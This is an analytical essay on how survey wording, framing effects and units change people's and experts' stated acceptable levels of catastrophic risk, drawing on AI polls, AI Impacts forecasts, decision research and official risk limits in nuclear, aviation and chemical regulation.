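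Results also depend on whether people can say they are unsure. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 32% were unsure or did not answer. If they had been forced to choose and had divided in the same way as the rest, 81% would have favoured slowing down, instead of 55%. SARA respondents had to choose on a similar question, and 74% worried more that the government would regulate AI too little, while 26% worried more that it would regulate too much. We don't know how many of the 933 would have preferred not to say.

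These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of wording, because the pollsters used different samples and asked different questions before the one on AI's pace. The news also changed quickly over the two weeks. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed reports that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, so some may have been repeating what they had just heard from people they considered experts. If one poll finds 48% and another finds 30%, there is no way to tell how much of the 18-point difference came from the wording, the samples or the news.

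### What stays the same from poll to poll

Results are steadier in several polls that asked people to weigh safety against speed or competition. Large majorities chose safety however the pollster described the trade-off. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of respondents said that safe and responsible development mattered more than staying ahead of the rest of the world. Quinnipiac found 86% in favour of independent safety standards for AI companies "even if it slows down AI development". In SARA, 72% wanted the government to put managing risks before driving innovation. The pattern predates the warnings of September 2026. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters in which eight in ten favoured a careful approach and two in ten wanted to advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China.

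Random answers would not produce majorities like these in survey after survey. Still, the sacrifices in these questions are fairly painless for most respondents. Slower innovation is abstract, and losing ground to China is more a worry for the government than for a family. When the benefit in SARA was something respondents could picture having themselves, 20 more years of life, only half turned down the risk. This suggests that the majorities for safety depend partly on the alternative. But the SARA question was about a different choice, so it doesn't show that those majorities would collapse if a poll named a larger benefit.

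Differences between groups also persist when poll wording changes, though their size varies. In Politico's poll, 58% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 backed a pause, compared with 44% of Donald Trump's voters. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) covers a newer poll, published on 8 October by the Associated Press and NORC, in which 64% of Americans said that AI was developing too fast, 27% that the pace was about right and 8% that it was too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast". As with people's estimates of death rates, the ranking may be more reliable than the level, so polls are probably a fair guide to which groups are more cautious about AI but a much poorer guide to how cautious they are.

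A wish for slower development is also weak evidence of people's views on catastrophe in particular. The Associated Press interviewed Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota whose main concern about AI is that it will take jobs, including his own. Roughly eight in ten Americans thought it highly important for the government to protect workers, and about as many thought the same about keeping AI under human control. If Theusch wants AI to slow down, we can't infer how much risk of extinction he would accept, because he might favour a slowdown even if that risk were zero.

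### When words replace numbers

In other polls, people rate the risk itself, but in words rather than numbers. In Politico's poll, 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it "moderate". In October, a poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos found that 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI, while 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*).

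These answers can express a view about what risk is acceptable as well as an estimate of the risk. A 2% chance of rain is low, but a 2% chance that everyone dies might well be "high" to someone who thinks it should be one in a million. Two people who both put the probability of extinction at 2% could therefore give different answers because they have different limits, and two people who share a limit could differ because one thinks extinction more likely. An analyst cannot separate the two judgments afterwards. Comparing the 33% for extinction with the 73% for hacking does not help, because people may require a much higher probability before they call the risk of an ordinary crime high.

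Asking for numbers avoids this problem, since a respondent can give one figure for how likely she thinks extinction is and another for the highest probability that should be allowed. But units and answer scales then affect the answers again. SARA's question about a 1% risk might have had a different result if it had described the risk as "10 in 1,000". A similar change made Spanish participants accept much less risk from medical treatments.

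### Has anyone tested the wording?

To find out whether the wording of the question changes how much risk people say they will accept, researchers would have to give different versions to randomly chosen groups from the same sample. YouGov did something close to this in 2023 for a pause in AI development, and support hardly changed across three ways of asking. If stated acceptable-risk levels were as stable, there would be a much stronger case for taking them seriously.

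The percentage of risk people say they will accept may be less stable than their support for a pause. A person can support a pause because she is generally uneasy about AI, and she will probably feel that unease however the question is worded. But general unease is too imprecise to determine a specific percentage. In the Forecasting Research Institute's odds survey, answers changed greatly with the format, although the survey asked for estimates of risk rather than acceptable levels of it, and changed two things at once. No one appears to have published an experiment that randomly varies how a survey asks for the acceptable risk of an AI catastrophe.

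An experiment to test the effect of wording would not have to be large. Researchers could ask half of a sample the size of SARA's whether they would accept a 1% risk in exchange for the benefits, and ask the other half about a risk of "10 in 1,000". With about 466 people in each group and acceptance near 50%, the margin of error on the difference would be between six and seven percentage points. Additional groups could consider a 0.1% or 0.01% risk. If acceptance barely differed between these risk levels, a wording effect too small for this experiment to detect reliably could still change the reported limit tenfold.

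## Is an answer that shifts with the question a mistaken answer?

Someone who accepts a 1% risk of catastrophe in one survey and refuses it in another may have contradicted herself, but the two surveys may also have asked her different things. There are three possibilities:

- The options differ. One survey offers a cure for cancer in return for the risk, and the other offers nothing.
- The information differs. Both surveys offer the cure, but the wording of one gives her a reason to expect less from it.
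- Nothing relevant differs. She names 1% when a survey asks about a year, and 1% again when it asks about a century.

A change in the options or the information can justify a change in a respondent's answer. If nothing relevant differs, one of her answers looks like a mistake, although some psychologists and philosophers dispute this.

### People accept options, not risks

Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues wrote *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (1980) as a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and developed it into a book, *Acceptable Risk*, the following year. They argue that, strictly speaking, nobody accepts a risk. People accept an option, with its benefits and costs as well as its risk, because they prefer it to the alternatives. A patient who agrees to an operation with a 1% risk of death has not approved of that risk, and she would switch to a safer operation if her surgeon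 offered one.

A person with perfectly steady values will have many acceptable-risk levels. Suppose a woman gives the benefits of an advanced AI system 2 points and subtracts 1 point for each percentage point of catastrophic risk. A system with a 1% risk then scores 2 − 1 = 1. She accepts it if the alternative scores less than 1, so her limit in each case, in percentage points, is 2 minus the alternative's score.

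| What happens if she refuses | Score of the alternative | Does she accept the 1% risk? | Highest risk she would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds the system | 0 | Yes | 2% |
| Developers take ten years longer, which lowers the benefits to 1.5 points and the risk to 0.1% | 1.4 | No | 0.6% |
| A rival builds the same system with a 3% risk | −1 | Yes | 3% |

Her limit varies fivefold while her values stay the same. An analyst could easily misread her answer in the last row. She would accept a 2.5% risk if a rival would otherwise build the system, but she would much rather that nobody built it.

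In the article *Acceptable Risk*, Fischhoff (1994) used this reasoning against the "de minimis" approach, in which regulators ignore any risk below some very low level. A tiny risk can still be unacceptable if the technology that causes it is useless, or if a safer one would do the same job. He added that nobody should decide which risks are acceptable without considering the views of the people exposed to them.

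Surveys often don't state the alternative to accepting the risk, so respondents supply their own. Two people with the same values might answer 0.6% and 3% because one imagines a careful delay and the other a reckless competitor. Neither has made a mistake, but an analyst who averages their answers gets a limit that fits neither situation.

Someone could defend any inconsistency by saying that the respondent must have imagined different options. This defense is convincing only when somebody can say how the options differed. Writing a risk as "10 in 1,000" rather than "1 in 100" does not change what a person gives up or receives, so the defense does not apply to answers that shift with that wording.

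### What a speaker's choice of words reveals

People can have good reason to give different answers about the same options if they learn something about those options from the wording. "85% of patients survive" and "15% of patients die" are logically equivalent, since neither can be true without the other. But in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, Sher and McKenzie (2006) count a framing effect as irrational only if the descriptions are also information equivalent, meaning that a listener can infer nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them.

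Speakers rarely choose at random. Suppose, for illustration, that doctors quote the survival rate for 80% of treatments that are better than usual and 40% of those that are worse, and the death rate for the rest. A patient who starts out thinking that either kind is equally likely should conclude from a survival rate that the treatment is better than usual with a probability of

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4) ≈ 67%

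After hearing a death rate, she should put that probability at only 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 25%. She would be right to prefer the treatment in the first case, even though both descriptions give the same number of survivors.

People seem to choose and interpret words this way. In one of Sher and McKenzie's experiments, participants sat in front of a full cup of water and an empty one. The experimenter asked them to pour half the water into the empty cup and then place either the "half-full" or the "half-empty" cup at the edge of the table. Both cups then held the same amount, but people asked for the half-empty one were more likely to choose the cup that had started full.

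*When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) describes a further experiment, which tested whether such inferences can produce a framing effect. People rated a basketball player as more valuable if they read that he "made 40% of shots" than if they read that he "missed 60% of shots". A second group read one of these descriptions and guessed how well a typical player shoots, and those who read "made" tended to guess lower. A third group read that the player made 40% of his shots and missed 60%, and also saw one of the second group's guesses. They rated him more highly when the guess came from someone who had read "made", even though nobody had framed his record for them. Participants who knew a lot about basketball, and so had less need to guess, showed a much weaker framing effect, but they were as susceptible as everyone else to the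 framing of a medical treatment.

If people draw inferences from a speaker's choice of words, they should draw fewer when they distrust the speaker or when the speaker had little freedom to choose the wording. *From preference shifts to information leaks* (Ghasemi, Harris and Newell, 2025) reports six experiments with 1,211 participants. The framing effect consistently shrank when the speaker and listener were competing, but only occasionally when the speaker had little freedom to choose the wording.

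Information leakage is a better defence of shifting risk estimates than of shifting limits. Someone unsure how dangerous AI is can reasonably take a hint from the way a researcher describes it. But a question about acceptable risk states the risk and asks whether she would accept it, so hints about the actual size of the risk should not affect her answer. A hint is relevant to her limit only if it concerns the benefits or the alternatives. For instance, she might infer from a scale that starts at 1% that nobody can make the technology safer than that.

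### Does "200" mean "at least 200"?

In the disease problem, most people prefer a programme that saves 200 of 600 people for certain to a gamble that saves 200 on average, but they reject the same programme when they read that 400 people will die. This reversal might have a simpler explanation. Mandel (2015) argues in *Communicating numeric quantities in context* that many people take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be. A reader who does so might expect 250 survivors. If she takes "400 people will die" in the same way, she might expect 450 deaths, which leaves 150 survivors. The certain programme then seems better than the gamble under the first wording and worse under the second. Her choices are sensible, because she has good reason to think the two wordings describe different programmes.

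Mandel tested this with a version of the problem about 600 people in a war-torn region. After participants had chosen, he asked how they had understood the number in the certain option. Of these participants, 64% said "at least", 30% said "exactly" and 6% said "at most". The framing effect appeared only among those who had read the number as "at least". Other participants saw a complete description, such as "200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved". Only 24% of them read the number as "at least", and the wording did not affect their choices. This evidence is weaker because participants explained their reading after choosing, so some may have settled on whichever reading made their choice look sensible.

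Mandel also tried adding the word "exactly". With the original wording, 58% chose the certain programme when they read about lives saved and 26% when they read about deaths. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%. The gap halved, but with about 38 people in each group, chance could easily explain the change. Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson, two of the psychologists behind Data Colada, repeated the experiment with about 98 people in each group. Their write-up, *Exactly* (Joe and Leif, 2013), reports a strong framing effect even with the added word. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had used "exactly" in his classes for years. Among his 250 most recent students, 63% chose to save 200 people for certain, but only 25% chose the same programme when it was described as 400 deaths.

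Mandel's better evidence was still that complete descriptions removed the framing effect, which several other researchers had also found. DeKay (2026) tested this in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, with 1,697 American adults who each made choices about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. An earlier study of his had found a framing effect with complete descriptions, but only 97 people had seen them, so he planned for 480 this time, and he found the effect again. He thinks the kind of ambiguity Mandel describes may be enough to produce a framing effect but is not necessary for one. McKenzie and colleagues, who defend many framing effects as rational, also doubt that the "at least" reading explains this one, since similar effects occur with sums of money, where few people would take a stated loss as a minimum.

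Mandel's reading could still matter in a survey about AI. A respondent who reads "a 1% risk of catastrophe" as "at least 1%" may refuse it because she suspects the true figure is higher. Her refusal is then weak evidence of whether she would accept a risk of exactly 1%.

### Is it irrational to be swayed by words alone?

Tversky and Kahneman held that people should give the same answer whenever the options and the information are the same. A disease programme has the same consequences for the same 600 people however it is described, so its description cannot be a reason to choose it. They thought that people violate this requirement, called description invariance, so persistently that no single theory could describe both how people choose and how they ought to choose. The economist Kenneth Arrow defended the same requirement in 1982, calling it extensionality.

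To support their view, Kahneman and Tversky also reported, without giving figures, that respondents who saw their conflicting answers side by side were usually puzzled and wished to be consistent. Later research suggests that many people feel no such wish. When Deborah Frisch asked participants who had shown the framing effect whether the two versions deserved the same answer, 69% agreed in one experiment and 47% in another.

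McKenzie and colleagues gave people arguments for and against consistency. In a version of the disease problem, about 20% of participants changed their choice when the wording changed. These participants rated answering differently as fairly reasonable, at 1.3 on a scale from −3 to 3, while the rest rated it 0.1. The arguments had little effect on either group. These ratings are hard to interpret because people who have just been inconsistent have a motive to call inconsistency reasonable. The analysis also excluded nearly half of the participants because they failed a comprehension question about the arguments.

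A stronger objection to Tversky and Kahneman is that they assume a person has complete preferences, meaning that for any two options she either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Without this assumption, two different answers do not prove that one is wrong. McKenzie and colleagues see no reason why a rational person's preferences must be complete. Her values may determine that she would accept a 0.1% risk in return for a cure for cancer and refuse a 1% risk, but not whether she would accept the risks in between. If she accepts 0.5% under one wording and refuses it under another, neither choice conflicts with her values.

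Having no preference is different from being indifferent. If she were exactly indifferent at 0.5%, lowering the risk to 0.49% would make her accept. If her values don't settle the matter, that reduction may leave her as unsure as before. Ariely and colleagues' wine buyer, who has a range of acceptable prices, is in much the same position.

### Bermúdez's defence of framing

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez makes a bolder claim, that a person's preferences can rationally change with how an option is described, even when she knows the descriptions refer to the same thing. His main example is Aeschylus's Agamemnon, whose Greek fleet cannot sail to Troy unless he sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia. Agamemnon prefers following the will of the goddess Artemis to failing his ships and people, and prefers failing them to murdering his daughter. Yet he knows that following Artemis's will and murdering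 his daughter are the same act.

Bermúdez does not think Agamemnon is confused. Each description draws attention to reasons that bear on the decision, and in his view nobody can consider a hard choice without describing it somehow. A person who insisted on one description would overlook part of what is at stake. So it can be rational to respond to a situation in conflicting ways if it is complex enough and the person cannot reduce her conflicting values to one scale.

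One reply is that Agamemnon's preferences hold only other things being equal. Considering only obedience, he prefers to obey Artemis, and considering only fatherhood, he prefers to spare his daughter. These preferences can conflict without being inconsistent. Another reply is that if the description changes what an act means to him, the description is part of what he is choosing between, and Arrow's principle still holds. On either reply, he has to do one or the other, and seeing both sides is not enough to decide which.

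His defence might apply to someone who firmly rejects AI development when it is described as "a gamble with everyone's children" and firmly supports it when it is described as "the best hope of curing our diseases". The philosopher Joshua Knobe suggested in 2025, on The Experimental Philosophy Blog, that framing effects in general may arise from intuitions that are each stable but contradict one another. This respondent's answer changes with the question because her values conflict, and a survey that used only one description would miss the values behind her other answer.

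Bermúdez's argument gives much less support to shifts caused by units. He defends people who know that the two descriptions are equivalent and see different reasons in each. Patients who accept less danger when it is stated per 1,000 presumably don't know that the format has changed their answer, and it is hard to think of a value that "55 in 1,000" brings to mind and "5.5 in 100" does not.

### When two harmless answers add up to a mistake

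Even if a person's preferences are incomplete, some pairs of choices are plainly bad for her. Kahneman and Tversky offered people two decisions together. Most preferred a sure gain of $240 to a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and most also preferred a 75% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. The 73% who made both choices ended up with a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options they turned down together gave a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whether they win or lose.

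A respondent can make the same kind of mistake by giving unrelated answers about a year and a century. Suppose she would accept a 1% annual risk of catastrophe for a century but, in a separate question, refuses any risk above 5% over the century. A constant 1% annual risk compounds to about 63% over a century, so for the same benefits she has accepted a 63% risk and refused a 6% one. She may have no settled view about risks between 5% and 63%, in which case neither answer would be wrong on its own. But she can't endorse both if she prefers less danger for the same benefit.

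McKenzie and colleagues doubt that such traps are common outside the laboratory, but risk regulation could easily produce one. Surveys usually put different wordings to different people, so perhaps no respondent ever contradicts herself. If one agency then bases an annual limit on one survey and another bases a century limit on the other, the agencies create the inconsistency.

### Sorting the shifts in acceptable-risk levels

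Most reported shifts fit one explanation better than the others, though few fit it perfectly. The table includes some shifts in estimates and prices because similar cues could affect limits.

| Shift | Best explanation | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 94% of Australians want AI to be at least as safe as aviation, but only half refuse a 1% risk in return for large benefits | Different options | They may not have thought of aviation's safety as a number |
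| People accept about a quarter as much risk from self-driving cars as from human drivers | Different options | They may not have believed the stated death rates |
| 48% of Americans back a pause in one poll and 30% would stop AI development in another | Different options | The samples and the surrounding questions also differed |
| Support for a seat-belt law rises from 54% to 78% when people read lifetime risks instead of risks per trip | Partly different information | The two texts also gave opposite advice about belts |
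| The median estimate of extinction risk falls from 5% to 1 in 15 million | Partly different information | Nobody has separated the examples from the odds format |
| Students accept a 15% risk of death when they see it per 100 patients and 5.5% when they see it per 1,000 | Nothing relevant differs | The answer scale may have suggested what a normal answer is |
| Random digits change what people will pay for a keyboard | Nothing relevant differs | People may have had no precise price in mind |
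| A person names the same limit for a year and for a century | Nothing relevant differs | She may expect the danger to last only a few years |

Self-driving cars are a borderline case. A death rate of 1 in 100,000 means the same number of deaths whether a person or a computer is driving, but a passenger in a self-driving car gives up control to a company and may reasonably care who is responsible for a crash. If she simply distrusts the machine, as the Korean and Chinese students seem to have done, she is doubting the stated death rate rather than setting a stricter limit. Better evidence about the car's safety could then change her answer without changing her values.

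People may have learned how rare some events are from the examples in the Forecasting Research Institute's odds survey, which would be a good reason to lower an estimate, but they learned nothing about extinction from the change from percentages to odds. Incomplete preferences don't justify the gap between the answers either, because people were estimating a fact. A person's evidence might leave her unsure whether the risk is 1% or 5%, but it could hardly support 5% and 1 in 15 million equally well.

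The strongest evidence of unjustified shifts in acceptable risk itself comes from the Spanish medical experiments. Both groups considered the same conditions and the same cure. Participants may have inferred from a scale of 1,000 patients that smaller risks were normal, but what other people consider normal is a weak reason for a patient to change how much risk she would accept for her own recovery.

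## Are experts and official risk limits any steadier?

Patients and survey respondents sometimes change their stated risk limits when only the wording of the question changes, so a government might prefer to ask experts or borrow a limit that regulators already use. Experts know more than the public about many facts, but that doesn't necessarily make them better judges of which risks are worth taking.

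### How experts respond to wording

In 1982 Barbara McNeil, Amos Tversky and two colleagues asked 424 physicians, 491 graduate students and 238 patients with other illnesses to imagine that they had lung cancer. They had to choose between two treatments with these results:

| Out of 100 patients | Surgery | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
| Alive just after treatment | 90 | 100 |
| Alive after one year | 68 | 77 |
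| Alive after five years | 34 | 22 |

Some participants read the numbers of survivors, and others read the matching numbers of deaths. Among the physicians, 84% chose surgery after reading about survivors, compared with 50% after reading about deaths. The effect was at least as large as it was among the patients. Surgery is the treatment that can kill at once, and "10 deaths against none" makes that danger more vivid than "90 survivors against 100". The physicians could have seen that the two versions matched by subtracting from 100. Their medical knowledge did little to protect them from the effect, probably because all the participants already had the relevant facts and only had to decide what mattered.

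Thomas Perneger and Thomas Agoritsas compared more than 1,400 doctors with about 1,100 recently discharged patients in Geneva in 2011. A new drug cut the death rate from 6% to 4%, and different groups read different descriptions of this result. About half of the doctors thought the drug better than the old one when they read that survival had risen from 94% to 96%, and about two-thirds did when they read the death rates. More than nine in ten did when they read only that it reduced deaths by a third. That description gave less information, since it would also fit a fall from 60% to 40%, so the fairest measure of the framing effect is the difference between the first two groups. The patients' answers varied in much the same way.

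The experiments closest to acceptable risk involved forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, who advise on whether a psychiatric patient is safe to release. In work that Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor published in 2000, some clinicians read that patients like Mr Jones had a 20% chance of committing a violent act, and 21% of these clinicians refused to discharge him. Others read that 20 out of every 100 such patients would commit one, and 41% refused. The researchers think the second wording made clinicians picture violent individuals. So even professionals' willingness to accept the same risk depended on how it was worded.

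The clinicians' own estimates of the probability of violence were lower when the answer scale had more options for small values, even after the researchers had taught them how to make such judgments. Clinicians who answered in frequencies also gave lower estimates than those who answered in percentages, yet they regarded a patient with the same estimated likelihood of violence as more dangerous. If a hospital switched both its estimates and its discharge limit from percentages to frequencies, the two changes might partly cancel out, but switching only one would change which patients it released.

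People whose job is to make decisions for others are no more consistent than anyone else. Lior Sheffer and colleagues gave decision problems to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel, and reported in 2018 that framing strongly affected how much risk they took. The politicians were also more likely than ordinary citizens to stick to whichever policy the researchers had labelled as the existing one. In a smaller 2014 experiment, Valerie Reyna and colleagues found larger framing effects among American intelligence agents than among college students, and the agents were more confident in their choices.

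Moral philosophers are perhaps the closest thing to experts on values. In 2015 Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers and other academics a version of the disease problem and dilemmas about whether to kill one person to save five. The philosophers were as susceptible as the other academics to framing and to the order of the dilemmas, even if they said they were experts on these problems or had held a stable opinion beforehand. Asking participants to pause and think about other ways of describing the case did not reduce these effects. The philosophers may still have been better at giving reasons for their answers, which the experiment did not measure.

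### When experience helps

Experience makes some judgments steadier. At a sports memorabilia show, the economist John List gave each participant one of two collectable items at random and offered to swap it for the other. If owning an item made no difference to its appeal, about half should have accepted, since about half would have received the item they liked less. Fewer than a quarter of ordinary visitors swapped, compared with about 45% of professional dealers, who trade all day and lose money if they grow attached to their stock.

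When American weather forecasters announce a 70% chance of rain, it rains on roughly 70% of those occasions. They make forecasts every day and find out the next day whether it rained. Dealers also get frequent feedback on their decisions. But a psychiatrist rarely learns what would have happened if she had released a patient she kept in hospital, and AI researchers get no feedback on their estimates of extinction risk.

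Knowing the arguments may at least make an AI expert harder to sway. The audience at the Harvard event on AI risk answered the same question before and after the talk. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 9 of the 15 people who knew little about the subject raised their estimates afterwards. None of the ten who called themselves experts did, and two lowered theirs. Ten people are too few to establish much, and most of the answer options covered a range of 15 or 20 percentage points, which could hide smaller changes. The wording also stayed the same, and an expert who resists a speaker might still give a different answer on a different scale.

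### AI researchers' forecasts

AI Impacts, a research organisation, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. These surveys provide the best evidence on how wording affects this group, because the organisers deliberately vary it. Their *FAQ* explains that they assign questions to respondents at random and keep each person in the same framing throughout. When the questions are about when AI will reach some milestone, half the respondents receive a year and give a probability, while the other half do the reverse. A researcher who thinks there is an even chance by 2045 should be able to report this either way, but the answers of those given a year tend to imply later dates.

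The definition of the milestone matters more. One question concerns the date when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Another concerns the date when every occupation could be fully automated. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second milestone should arrive no later than the first. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the report on the 2023 survey, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the newest edition, give these dates for a 50% chance:

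| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large. People asked about occupations may have given a later final date because they first considered particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last to go, and imagined how hard it would be to replace surgeons or judges. The gap has narrowed with each survey, but it is still longer than most careers. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving a range, such as 2048 to 2103, rather than a single year.

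The wording of questions about extinction has had smaller effects. In 2023 the organisers tried three versions on randomly chosen respondents, including a new one, described in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), that limited the period to a century:

| What causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
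| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Loss of control is one way AI advances could cause extinction, but people could also misuse AI to kill everyone. The estimate for extinction from loss of control should therefore be no higher than the estimate for extinction from AI advances overall, but its median is twice as high. Naming a specific mechanism probably made the danger easier to imagine. Adding a time limit hardly changed the answers, even though it excludes some of the risk. Depending on the version of the question, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%.

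AI Impacts changed only the event it asked about, and its respondents always typed a percentage, so its twofold shift isn't directly comparable to the 750,000-fold drop in the public's median when the Forecasting Research Institute switched from percentages to odds and added examples. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that gives AI researchers, or the tournament's superforecasters, examples of rare events and a choice of odds. Superforecasters are practised at using small probabilities, so their estimates would probably shift less than the public's. But expert estimates of extinction risk appear steady partly because researchers have varied the procedure so little.

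The newest edition also shows how a summary can exaggerate a change. AI Impacts ran the survey in December 2024, analysed 1,580 respondents from nearly 20,000 invitations, and published the results in September 2026. The median answer to the general extinction question rose from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Many people answer such questions with round numbers like 5% and 10%. If nobody chooses a number between those two, and the share who say 10% or more rises from 49% to 51%, the median can double even though hardly anyone has changed their mind.

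AI researchers seem much less concerned about extinction when the question is open. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked 4,260 AI researchers in 2024 what one thing most worried them about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, fewer than named misinformation or job losses. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking for a probability, as AI Impacts did, conceals researchers' uncertainty and excludes other ways of thinking about risk. The two surveys' results are compatible, though, because a researcher can put extinction at 10% and still worry more about misinformation, which she sees every day. People mostly answer an open question with what comes to mind first, but to give a probability they have to think about an event they might never have mentioned.

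Experts in machine learning can also know little about this particular risk. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts. A third of them had never heard of the alignment problem, the difficulty of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, or knew only its name. The experts who knew least about such ideas were the least concerned. Reading about them may increase concern, or people who are already concerned may read more.

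None of these surveys asked AI researchers what probability of extinction they would accept. The closest question, in the newest AI Impacts survey, was which pace of development would make them most optimistic. Portfolio reports that 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one, while 51% of researchers gave extinction or similar disempowerment at least a 10% chance. If the same people answered both questions, at least 14% saw a risk of 10% or more and did not favour slowing down. Some of them may doubt that a slower pace would make AI safer, and others may think the benefits are worth the danger.

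### Where official limits came from

Regulators' limits do not change from one questionnaire to the next. They also specify a unit, a period and the people at risk, which survey questions often leave open. But the numbers often have a weaker basis than their precision suggests.

The best-known official risk limit is the American rule that a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of cancer is small enough to ignore. In 1961 Nathan Mantel and W. Ray Bryan of the National Cancer Institute proposed 1 in 100 million as a standard of "virtual safety" for chemicals that cause cancer. The Food and Drug Administration suggested the same figure in 1973 for traces of animal drugs in meat, then relaxed it to 1 in a million in its 1977 rule. Kathryn Kelly investigated the history in 1991 and found no scientific basis for the one-in-a-million figure. Mantel told her that he and Bryan had pulled their figure out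 of a hat.

American agencies did not follow the one-in-a-million rule uniformly either. In 1987 Curtis Travis and colleagues reviewed 132 federal decisions on substances that cause cancer. When few people were at risk, regulators rarely acted on lifetime risks below about 1 in 10,000. When much of the population was at risk, the threshold was closer to 1 in a million. The two thresholds need not be inconsistent, because the same individual risk causes far more deaths in a large population.

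British limits came from comparisons with existing dangers. The Health and Safety Executive published its reasoning in 1988, after a long public inquiry into Sizewell B, a proposed nuclear power station. It set the highest tolerable risk of death for workers at 1 in 1,000 a year, roughly the risk in the most dangerous ordinary jobs. For the public it chose 1 in 10,000 a year, about the risk of dying on the road at the time. It called a risk of 1 in a million a year "broadly acceptable". A risk between these levels is only "tolerable", meaning that people put up with it for the sake of the benefits. The operator must reduce such a risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

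Like Starr's method, this uses the dangers people already live with as the reference point. British road deaths have since fallen from about 5,000 a year in the late 1980s, or 1 in 11,000 people, to around 1,600 in recent years, or 1 in 40,000. If the regulator made the same comparison today, its limit would be about a quarter as high. The official limit has stayed the same because institutions keep their rules, which is different from having a settled view of how much risk is worth taking.

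The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted its safety goals in 1986, seven years after the accident at Three Mile Island. It decided that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of dying in accidents, and no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying of cancer. Since about 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year and 2 in 1,000 died of cancer, the goals work out as

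0.001 × 5/10,000 = 1 in 2 million a year

0.001 × 2/1,000 = 1 in 500,000 a year

The Commission could defend 0.1% as an addition nobody would notice, but it could have used the same argument for 1% or 0.01%, which would have made the limits ten times higher or lower.

Aviation's one-in-a-billion limit has a similar history. Regulators started from the accident record, which showed about one serious accident per million flight-hours, of which about a tenth came from failures of the aircraft's systems. They wanted new aircraft to do no worse, which allowed a total of 1 in 10 million per hour for system failures. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 systems whose failure could be catastrophic, and divided the total among them:

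1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1 in a billion per flight-hour

The official guidance describes the figure of 100 as arbitrary. The result is a good engineering target because designers can use it to determine how reliable each part must be, but it does not show that passengers would accept a one-in-a-billion risk and refuse one in 100 million.

Converting the limits to the same unit reveals how far apart they are:

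| Official limit or goal | Yearly risk of death or cancer for one person |
|---|---|
| British upper limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 |
| US nuclear goal, cancer | 1 in 500,000 |
| British "broadly acceptable" level | 1 in 1 million |
| US nuclear goal, accidents | 1 in 2 million |
| US rule for animal drugs in food, spread over 70 years | 1 in 70 million |

Two of these limits are usually called "one in a million", but the British one is per year and the American one is per lifetime, so the British one is 70 times higher. Some of the differences in the table are reasonable, because some figures are upper limits and others mark risks too low to need action. The regulators also considered different benefits and alternatives.

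Countries differ even more over accidents that kill many people at once, which are the closest official parallel to an AI catastrophe. British guidance from 2001 treats the risk from an industrial site as intolerable if an accident killing 50 or more people is likelier than 1 in 5,000 a year. Dutch planners have used a formula in which the yearly chance of an accident that kills *N* or more people should not exceed

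1 / (1,000 × *N*²)

For 50 deaths, the Dutch formula gives a limit of 1 in 2.5 million a year, 500 times stricter than the British limit. Nobody wrote either rule with extinction in mind. If the British limit falls in proportion to the number of deaths, it reaches 1 in 800 billion a year for 8 billion deaths, while the Dutch formula gives 1 in 64 billion trillion. Each rule works for the accidents its authors considered, but together they provide no usable limit for a much larger one.

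### What counts as acceptable in AI frameworks

AI companies mostly avoid choosing an acceptable probability of harm. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework classifies a model's capabilities as "High" if they could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if they could open up unprecedented new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm, but the framework leaves the company to decide what probability is low enough.

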